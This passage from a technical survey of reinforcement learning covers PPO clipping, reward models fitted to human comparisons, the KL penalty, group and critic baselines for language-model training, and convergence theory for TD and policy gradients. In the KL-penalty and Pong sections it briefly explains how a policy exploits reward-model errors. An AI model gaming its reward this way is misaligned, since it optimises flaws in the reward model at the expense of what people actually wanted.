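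PPO limits the relative change in a word's probability, which suits language models less well. With a 20% limit, a word with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, limited the absolute change instead, which prevented a collapse that PPO suffered in a small maths test.

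### A reward model fitted to comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined policy gradients with a learned reward. A person watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward for each step, and a policy gradient method maximised the predicted rewards. Comparison, reward learning and policy training ran at the same time, so people kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour.

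Their model of the person's choice was:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = sigmoid(R₁ − R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and resembles the one that converts the gap between two chess ratings into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

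"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used policy gradient methods because the reward changes while the policy is learning, and these methods seemed to work better under those conditions. It used TRPO to train simulated robots and an actor-critic method to train Atari agents.

On eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The evidence is somewhat thin, because human feedback was tested in only one run per task and one of the paper's authors made the comparisons on two tasks. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. Agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, they did better than a similar agent trained on the real score, because people in effect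 shaped the reward by favouring any progress towards passing other cars.

Comparisons also made it possible to train behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were much worse. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were very long. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had moved to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover.

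### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With a language model, a person compares two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, and the reward model gives each whole answer one score r(x, y). The probability of preferring y₁ is sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). As in Pong, the scores are trustworthy only for answers similar to those that people have compared. The usual objective therefore penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this training:

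maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β makes the policy follow the reward less closely. (In the previous section, a larger β meant that the demonstrator picked better actions more consistently.) A policy gradient method can apply the penalty by using r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward. Differentiating the penalty also produces a term −β E[∇ log π_θ], which is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't bias the gradient.

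The best policy has a simple formula. For a given prompt, define:

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives:

Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π∗(y)) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗)

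Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π∗. This optimum is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0. The optimal policy gives the good answer 23 per cent of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, 45 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.96 per cent at β = 0.1. Lowering β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly scores a nonsense answer 5 and everything else 0, and the reference model produces that answer once in a million times, the optimal policy produces it 2 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.2. A weak penalty is enough to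 restrain the policy only if the reward model's errors are small.

The formula describes the ideal policy, which training may not reach. Many developers leave out the penalty when a program can check answers reliably, as in mathematics. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty has become less common since researchers turned to such tasks.

### A constant that cancels

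The predicted choice between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves these predictions the same, so no amount of same-prompt comparison data can determine c(x). A reward model might score a pair of answers to one prompt 0 and 1, and an equally good pair of answers to another prompt 10 and 11.

The constant c(x) doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every term for that prompt by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when divided by Z. But it can make learning noisier. If the baseline is the average over both prompts, 5.5, the four advantages are −5.5, −4.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The policy gradient is still correct on average, but most of each update is noise.

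Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores, but subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt removes it exactly. If two responses score 0 and 1 on one prompt and 10 and 11 on another, subtracting the averages, 0.5 and 10.5, gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 on both prompts. A learned critic also removes the constant, but only as accurately as it predicts each prompt's average score.

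### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the MDP for this task, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. The reward is zero until the answer is finished, when the reward model or an automatic checker scores it. Developers usually set γ = 1 because they care about the whole answer, not how soon it ends.

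Without randomness in the transitions, the TD error of a perfect critic equals the advantage of each token exactly, not just on average. Suppose a critic predicts the chance that an answer will turn out correct. It gives 0.25 before the first token, then 0.5 and 0.4, and the third token completes a correct answer worth 1:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, λ = 0 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
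| GAE, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage because the answer's estimated value fell slightly after it. REINFORCE gives every token the same credit, in effect treating the whole answer as one action.

### Baselines without a critic

Early systems that trained language models on human feedback mostly used PPO with a learned critic. The critic is normally another large language model, so it needs a lot of memory, and it has to learn while the policy it evaluates keeps changing. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one. They cited critics' memory use and unreliable value estimates, and the simplicity of training without them.

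Language models also make a critic easier to replace, because a model can answer the same prompt many times, whereas a robot can rarely return to exactly the same state. The average reward of the model's answers to a prompt estimates the prompt's value without training a critic.

The two best-known policy-gradient methods that compute a baseline from several answers to the same prompt are REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *TRCA* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, credits RLOO to Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) and GRPO to Shao and colleagues (2024). RLOO samples K answers to a prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other K − 1. This average does not depend on the answer it is compared with, so the gradient stays unbiased. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, divides by the group's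 standard deviation, and normally keeps PPO's clipping.

For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

| Reward | Leave-one-out | Minus the group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 0 (each of three) | −⅓ | −0.25 | −0.58 |

With four answers in a group, subtracting the group's mean reward gives advantages exactly three quarters the size of the leave-one-out advantages, because each answer's own reward makes up a quarter of its baseline. This makes the update smaller but does not change its direction. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

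### The bias from dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more influence than others. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a large group is about √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore multiplies the prompt's gradient by 2 at p = 0.5 and by about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The average update (leaving clipping aside) becomes:

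∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p)

GRPO maximises the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt, instead of the sum of p. These objectives can conflict. Suppose a small change to the model would raise its success rate from 50 to 52 per cent on one prompt and lower it from 98 to 97 per cent on another. The average success rate would rise, but GRPO weights the gain by 2, giving 0.04, and the loss by 7.1, giving 0.07, so it moves the model in the opposite direction. GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves as to very hard ones, where the extra weight might be useful.

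GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards is a worse problem when rewards are not just 0 or 1. If the two answers in a group score 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, just as if they had scored 0 and 1. This discards the size of the difference, which a reward model fitted to Bradley–Terry comparisons estimates. Dr. GRPO, a variant published in 2025, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

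### Long agent tasks

By 2026 developers were training language models as agents that issue commands, read the results and continue for dozens or hundreds of turns. Each attempt takes a lot of compute, and a group baseline needs several attempts at the same task. The baseline cannot be computed until the slowest attempt finishes, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit, even if only a few commands decided the outcome.

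In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) returned to PPO with a full-size critic to train a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns. On the 89 tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model's success rate rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. A GRPO trial with the same reward and hardware reached 51.7 per cent. However, Yang and colleagues evaluated the GRPO model only after 10 and 20 training steps, while PPO went through the training tasks three times, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence of how well GRPO could have done with more training.

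*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) compares GRPO with SAO, a method that attempts each task once, uses each attempt as soon as it finishes, and gets its baseline from a critic. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent, while GRPO with the same clipping reached 27.0. On the maths competition AIME 2025, SAO scored 97.3 and GRPO 93.5. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used SAO to train it.

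The critic may not account for all of these gains, because a batch of 128 attempts covered 128 different tasks with SAO but only 16 with GRPO. But when Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with a running average of each task's recent rewards, the AIME score dropped to 79.8, so attempting each task once was not enough without a good baseline.

The most systematic comparison is by Wei and colleagues, who carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO and varied the batch size, meaning the number of attempts per update:

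| Task | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, one answer per problem | 4 and 16 | best version of PPO ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Maths, one answer per problem | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO ahead or tied |
| Terminal tasks, up to 64 turns | 128 and 512 | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points |
| Terminal tasks, up to 64 turns | 2,048 | tied within 0.6 points |

They explain the pattern by the direction of the gradient estimate. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, so that c = 1 means no bias in direction. Let ν measure the noise in a single attempt relative to the size of the average update. With a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is roughly:

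c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, and one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts, the cosine is 0.64 with the critic and 0.30 without it, so the critic helps a lot. With 10,000 attempts, the cosines are 0.90 and 0.95, because a larger batch removes noise but not bias. The cosines are equal at about 3,700 attempts. On a simulated running robot, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's ν rose from 144 with episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 with episodes of 200. This fits the finding that GRPO needs larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

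Compute use follows the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched the performance of GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO's performance with 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, with a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Beyond having a critic, PPO benefited from the critic's earlier training on 16,000 attempts and its access to the hidden tests that decided the reward. GRPO divided by the standard deviation in all the language-model runs, which introduces a known bias.

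Others are trying to fix the problems of group baselines without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempts each task once and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. It also discards attempts if the policy has since moved too far from the one that produced them, and gives every attempt equal weight regardless of length. Without equal weighting, long failures outweighed short successes, and answers grew until 45 per cent of them hit the length limit. On maths problems, training stayed stable for 6,000 updates, and accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of an otherwise identical method with a group baseline. Hu and colleagues did not report a direct comparison with a critic. The batch average also does not remove constants that differ between prompts. This matters little when a program marks answers right or wrong, but it could matter with a reward model trained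 on comparisons.

Methods without a critic can also assign credit to individual steps. *TRCA* describes one, GiGPO, that compares actions taken from the same intermediate state in different attempts. This works only if attempts pass through the same states.

The evidence so far favours critics when batches are small and attempts are long and compute-intensive. With large batches, a group baseline does about as well and uses less compute.

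### What the new critics learn from

These critics only partly return to temporal-difference learning. Hou et al., Qi et al. and Wei et al. all train the critic with λ = 1, so it learns to predict the final reward directly. They use TD errors only to compute the actor's advantages from the critic's values. The critic's own training therefore avoids bootstrapping, one part of the deadly triad.

Qi and colleagues tested λ = 0.99, which builds the critic's target partly from the critic's own earlier predictions, on 1,460 maths problems that the model could already solve. The critic soon matched this target almost perfectly, yet the policy's training was unstable. Training on the final reward was faster and more stable. They also kept the critic's output within the range of possible rewards, since an unrestricted network sometimes predicted a chance of success above 1 or below 0. On a set of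 about 40,000 problems, their method beat Dr. GRPO when both used the same total number of answers. Their method used one answer per problem, while Dr. GRPO used 16. They did not test their method on long agent tasks.

The actor's λ also needs care because answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At λ = 0.99, the final TD error, which contains the reward, has a weight of only 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 steps earlier. The rest of the advantage comes from the critic's predictions between the two tokens. All three groups therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for an answer of L tokens, where α is now a constant and not a step size. At α = 1.5, the final error has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, however long the answer is.

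Even this much bootstrapping may add little. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 on a 0-to-1 scale at every batch size. The critic helped mainly as a baseline in those tasks. They did not report the same test for language models, where using a critic to distinguish good steps from bad ones might matter more.

A critic also has to be accurate to be useful, but accuracy alone is not enough. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, identifies errors in the advantages as the central problem when the critic has had no large-scale pretraining. In early runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate. Its predictions became useful after 30 steps instead of 50, but the policy's reward did not improve. They concluded that the reward held too little information, since most attempts at hard tasks scored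 zero. They then rewarded the agent for each test it passed, so the critic had partial progress to predict.

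## Convergence speed and global optimality, 2018 to 2026

The older convergence theorem for linear TD gave no rate, and those for policy gradients guaranteed only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a poor policy. From 2018 on, researchers worked out how fast both methods converge and when policy gradients reach the best policy.

### A rate for linear TD

Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, bounded the distance between TD(0) and its limit w∗ after any given number of steps. They assumed on-policy data, bounded rewards, linearly independent features and feature vectors of length at most 1. The value estimates at w∗ may differ from the true values.

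TD does not follow the gradient of any error, but two inequalities make it behave much like gradient descent. Let g(w) be the average update at weights w, before multiplying by the step size:

(w∗ − w) · g(w) ≥ (1 − γ) ‖V_w − V_{w∗}‖²

‖g(w)‖ ≤ 2 ‖V_w − V_{w∗}‖

The first comes from the 1997 convergence proof. The second limits how far an update can overshoot. With a step size of (1 − γ)/4, they combine to give:

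‖w_{t+1} − w∗‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w∗‖² − ¼ (1 − γ)² ‖V_{w_t} − V_{w∗}‖²

Every average update therefore brings the weights closer to w∗. The speed of convergence depends on ω, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ_s d(s) x(s) x(s)ᵀ, where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. ω is small when some change in the weights barely affects the values. When the values are stored in a table, ω is the share of time spent in the least visited state.

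Real updates are noisy, and Bhandari and colleagues proved two main rates for independent samples. With a constant step size of 1/√T, averaging the weights over T steps gives a mean squared value error of at most (D² + 2σ²)/((1 − γ)√T), where D is the initial distance to w∗ and σ² measures the noise at w∗. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t and depend on ω, the error falls in proportion to 1/T, but the constant can grow like 1/ω².

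The second bound shrinks faster, but it can remain the weaker guarantee for a very long time. If γ = 0.9, D and σ are both 1, and the learner visits the rarest state in a table once in 1,000 steps, then after a million steps the first bound is 0.03 and the second is about 308. The second becomes smaller only after roughly 700 trillion steps.

The faster rate also requires knowing ω, because a step size of c/t makes convergence very slow if c is too small. Without noise, the error in the slowest direction is multiplied by 1 − cκ/t at step t, where κ is the strength of the pull towards w∗ in that direction. After many steps, the error is proportional to t^(−cκ). In the worst case, a guess for ω that is 20 times too high gives cκ = 0.1, and reducing the error tenfold then takes ten billion times as many steps.

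### Learning from one continuous run

An agent usually learns from consecutive steps, which are not independent. The current weights and the next update both depend on recent states, so the update is biased. The bias is small if the weights change slowly, which they do if the updates are bounded. But the size of an update depends on the size of the weights, which the proof still has to bound.

Bhandari and colleagues avoided this circularity by adding a projection step that scales the weight vector back to a chosen length R whenever it grows longer than R. The proof requires R to be at least the length of w∗, which is unknown. Their bounds also grow with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the state of the process depends little on where it started.

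Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. Bhandari and colleagues credit Korda and La with the first finite-time analysis of TD(0), in 2015, but report that other researchers found serious errors in it. A computer-checked proof would exclude such errors, and the 2025 Lean proof does so for the asymptotic convergence of tabular Q-learning.

Others had removed the projection by 2019, but their step sizes still depended on ω. Three papers from 2026 remove more requirements. In *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, Lee and Orabona (2026) use step sizes proportional to 1/(√t log t), divided by the mixing time. They prove that the weights then stay bounded with high probability without projection. The averaged weights achieve the better of the two rates, and the user does not need to know ω.

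In *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) shrink the step size exponentially to 1/T of its initial value over T steps. With a small added penalty on the weights, the method needs neither ω nor the mixing time, and the guarantee covers the final weights instead of an average. However, the user must fix T in advance, and the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as mixing slows, whereas most earlier bounds grow only in proportion to the mixing time.

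Kobeissi and Berthier (2026), in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a 1/T rate that doesn't depend on ω, which other researchers had thought generally impossible. The constant grows with the number of weights instead. Their proof covers only independent samples, an assumption they argue is realistic when a program draws its data at random from a large store of past experience, as AlphaGo Zero did from 500,000 games.

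| Analysis | Data | What the user must know | Dependence on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, slow rate | one run | a radius R that contains w∗ | none |
| Bhandari and colleagues, fast rate | one run | R and ω | yes |
| Lee and Orabona | one run | mixing time | only in the fast rate |
| Li and colleagues, with penalty | one run | T | yes |
| Kobeissi and Berthier | independent samples | nothing about the task except γ | none |

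### Why a policy gradient can avoid bad local optima

An earlier example had an agent choose left or right twice, for a return of 2 after two rights, 1 after two lefts and 0 otherwise. With one probability p for both choices, gradient steps from p = 0.3 led to the worse outcome. Suppose instead that the agent has a separate probability in every state: p for going right first, q for going right again, and u for going right after a first left. The expected return is:

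J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − u)

If all three are zero, the return is 1 and no small change improves it. The agent never reaches the state after a first right, so it never learns that going right again gives a reward of 2. If some training episodes start in that state, q rises. Once q is above ½, going right first becomes the better choice, and the agent finds the best policy. J is not concave, but it has no bad local optimum when training covers the states well enough.

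This holds for any MDP with a separate probability for every action in every state. Let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to s under π, and d∗(s) the number under an optimal policy π∗. The gap between their returns is the sum of π's advantages along the path that π∗ takes:

J(π∗) − J(π) = Σ_s d∗(s) Σ_a π∗(a|s) A^π(s, a) ≤ max_s [d∗(s)/d(s)] × Σ_s d(s) max_a A^π(s, a)

The last sum is the largest first-order improvement available from changing π's probabilities. If no small change helps, this sum is zero, and the gap is also zero as long as the ratio d∗(s)/d(s) is finite. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proved this property, called gradient domination, and used it to derive a convergence rate. The ratio measures how well the training data cover the states that an optimal policy visits. In the example, it is infinite until some episodes start after a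 first move right.

### Rates for softmax policies

Most programs use a softmax policy, which has a score θ(s, a) for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The gradient for each score is d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a). The factor π(a|s) makes the gradient small when the best action is unlikely, even if its advantage is large.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out the consequences for exact gradients. With a single state and best action a∗, they showed that:

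‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a∗) × (J∗ − J)

A gradient step of suitable size raises J by at least a constant times ‖∇J‖². If π(a∗) never falls below some c > 0, each step shrinks the gap between J and its maximum by at least a constant times c² times the gap squared. The reciprocal of the gap therefore grows by at least a constant times c² per step, so after t steps the gap is at most of order 1/(c²t). Mei and colleagues proved that such a c always exists, and extended the result to MDPs in which training can start in any state. They also proved that plain softmax policy gradient with step sizes up to 1 cannot converge faster than order 1/t in any MDP.

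The constant c can be very small. In the earlier example, where the agent takes an action that pays 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and otherwise one that pays 0, the gradient p(1 − p) is only 0.0099 at p = 0.01. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the approximate number of updates is:

| Change in p | Updates |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 1,080 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 1,080 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 9,050 |

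The last row shows the 1/t rate: cutting the gap to a tenth takes about ten times as many updates.

Entropy regularisation adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward, which penalises near-certain choices. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks exponentially. This speed-up occurs even with exact gradients, so it does not come only from better exploration. But the method converges to a different policy. When there is only one state, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). In the two-action example, it chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 99.995 per cent at τ = 0.1.

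Exponential convergence can also be slow. Near its target, each update reduces θ's remaining distance by a fraction equal to the step size times τp(1 − p). With a step size of 0.1, reducing that distance tenfold takes about 440 updates at τ = 0.5 but 5 million at τ = 0.1. Convergence is therefore slow when τ is small enough to bring the target policy close to the true optimum. Mei and colleagues suggested switching the regularisation off after a first phase or lowering τ gradually, but had only partial results for the second approach.

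### How the gradient can lead into a trap

Each exact policy-gradient update raises the probability of the best action when there are two actions, but can lower it when there are three. Mei and colleagues tested three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities for these actions, in the same order, were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

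In the second case, the average reward is 0.149, so the first two actions have advantages of 0.851 and 0.751. The gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the second action's score rises 4.4 times as fast as the first's. The agent soon takes the second action nearly every time. The best action's advantage is then only about 0.1, and its gradient is that advantage times a tiny probability.

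Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, point out that bad actions make the trap harder to escape. These actions pull the average reward below that of the common action, which gives the common action a positive advantage and makes it even more common.

In an MDP with many states, such delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed MDPs with n states and at most three actions per state. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and training starts in every state equally often. Even so, the number of updates needed to bring the average gap below 0.07 is at least:

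(c₁/η) × n^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The construction is a chain of key states. In each one, the best action looks worse than the others until the agent has learned to act well in states further along the chain. Meanwhile, updates make the best action less likely, so its gradient is tiny by the time it looks best. Apart from constant factors, the number of updates a key state needs is at least the number needed by the one learned two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one key state needs 1,000 updates, those learned two, four and six places after it need about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

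This does not contradict the 1/t rate, because the constant c in that rate can be extremely small. The result is also a worst case, since the theorem requires γ above 0.96 and a number of states at least an unspecified constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is already 244 million at γ = 0.96. But it shows that good coverage and exact gradients do not guarantee convergence at a reasonable speed.

The natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, avoids the problem when gradients are exact. It needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the optimal value, regardless of the number of states.

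Mei and Osband propose a change that takes less computation. They multiply each action's term in the gradient by a weight that is close to zero for rare actions with a negative advantage. In the limiting version, which drops all negative terms, the bound on the time to leave a trap depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the wrong action's probability to the best action's. The bound is also inversely proportional to the combined probability of all the alternatives, so escape can still be slow if they are all rare.

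Sampling less often can also speed up convergence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied a version of REINFORCE that takes S gradient steps before it draws new data from the current policy. Each round moves the policy towards one in which every action's old probability is multiplied by its reward, so the best action becomes more likely relative to all the others. Suppose there are K actions with positive rewards, and the best one starts with a small probability x. Ordinary REINFORCE can stay trapped for on the order of x^(−(K−1)) steps, whereas the modified version with S of order 1/x needs only about (1/x) log(1/x) steps. With three actions and x = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps for ordinary REINFORCE and 460 for the modified version, ignoring constants. The analysis assumes exact averages and a single state.

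### When the gradient comes from samples

With sampled gradients, a fast method can settle on the wrong action forever. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8 and start with equal probability, and the agent uses the natural gradient with a step size of 1 and no baseline. The sampled natural gradient divides the reward by the probability of the action taken, so each choice of the worse action raises its score by at least 0.8. If the agent keeps choosing it, the probability of the better action goes from 0.5 to 0.168, 0.072, 0.032 and 0.014, and keeps falling by more than half at each step. The chance that the agent never tries the better action is 0.5 × 0.832 × 0.928 × 0.968 × …, or about 36 per cent.

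Ordinary REINFORCE with a softmax policy is slower, which prevents it from getting stuck on the worse action. Its update is proportional to one minus the probability of the action taken, so the updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. After n consecutive choices of the worse action, the better one still has a probability of roughly 1/(0.8n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent will try the better action again with probability one.

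*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that REINFORCE can reach a global optimum when each update uses a single episode. Its version of the algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and weakens that penalty in phases. The gap between the policy's expected return and the optimal return, averaged over all episodes, converges to zero with probability one.

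*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for small or shrinking steps by proving that REINFORCE reaches a globally optimal policy at any constant learning rate in finite-horizon MDPs, where every episode has a limited length. The central step is showing that the agent samples every action infinitely often, which earlier results had guaranteed for only two actions. The paper also dropped the assumption that all actions have different average rewards, which is reasonable for a single state but not for an MDP.

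REINFORCE can converge with a constant step size because the noise in its updates shrinks as the policy becomes certain. The update for the usual action approaches zero, and the other actions become rare. The theorem cannot extend to every policy with shared parameters, since the two-choice example with a single p has a bad local optimum. Convergence in the limit can also take a very long time.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit convergence rates for sampled policy gradients in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. For softmax with entropy regularisation, the number of samples in its bound grows exponentially with some properties of the task. Replacing both the softmax and the entropy with a matching pair based on the Tsallis divergence makes the growth polynomial. Under entropy regularisation, the target probability of an action that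 is worse by g shrinks like exp(−g/τ). With the Tsallis pair, it shrinks only like a power of τ/g, so no action becomes rare enough to flatten the gradient as severely.

### Approximation error is the wrong test

Results for policies with fewer parameters than actions usually bound the gap by an optimisation error plus a multiple of the approximation error, which measures how badly the features fit the true values. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that approximation error does not determine whether the method finds the best action. Their examples have one state and four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two features, and its score is a weighted sum of them:

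| Features of the four actions | Approximation error | Reward reached by softmax gradient | Reward reached by natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.23 | 9 | 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.32 | 8 | 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.56 | 9 | 8 |

The errors are nearly equal and far larger than 3, the largest possible gap, so the usual bounds are not useful here. Yet both methods succeed on the first problem, and each fails on one of the other two, though not the same one.

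The success of the softmax gradient depends partly on whether some weights can rank the actions in the same order as their rewards. In the first problem, weights of −1 and −1 do this, giving scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the second, no weights can. Ranking the third action above the fourth requires a negative first weight, and ranking the first above the second requires a negative second weight. But with a negative second weight, ranking the second action above the third requires a positive first weight. Correct ranking guarantees success only if the features also meet a condition called non-domination. Without it, the softmax gradient can fail even when the features fit the rewards perfectly.

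The natural gradient succeeds exactly when the best action has the highest score in the least-squares fit to the rewards. In the third problem, the fitted scores are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so the method chooses the second action. When the natural gradient works, it is much faster than the softmax gradient. On the first problem, Mei and colleagues show it taking 85 updates, compared with 8.5 million for the softmax gradient.

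These results concern a single state. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, note that it is unclear how the ordering conditions apply to MDPs. They prove that softmax policy gradient with entropy regularisation converges exponentially, even for continuous states and actions. The proof assumes exact gradients and features that can represent every policy's action values, up to a constant for each state.

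### Which assumptions fail with a learned reward

The theorems for tabular policies don't apply to a language model trained on a reward model, because the same weights determine its answers to every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. The theorems for linear features don't apply either, because a network's features change during training. Mei and Osband constructed an example with shared parameters in which their method stops at a poor policy, although it always finds the best one in the tabular case. Their method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient when training a neural network to classify handwritten digits.

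Coverage is also incomplete, because the global results for softmax policies in MDPs assume that training can start in any state. A language model's training normally starts from prompts, not from partly written answers. If the model almost never begins a good line of reasoning, it gets almost no data about how to continue it. Pretraining probably reduces this problem by giving sensible answers a reasonable probability from the start.

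The theorems also assume a fixed reward. If developers freeze the reward model, this assumption holds, and the global optimum is the policy that scores best on that model, even where the model is wrong. If they update the reward model during training, the objective changes and the guarantee no longer applies. A policy that has nearly converged also responds slowly to the change. If the new reward favours an action that the policy takes only 0.1 per cent of the time, the agent starts from p = 0.001, as in the two-action example, where reaching p = 0.5 takes about 10,100 exact updates.

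Finally, the gradients are not exact. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and a developer samples 16 answers, there is an 85 per cent chance that all are wrong. When that happens, a method with a group baseline learns nothing from that problem.

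## What the update rules imply about trained agents, 2016 to 2026

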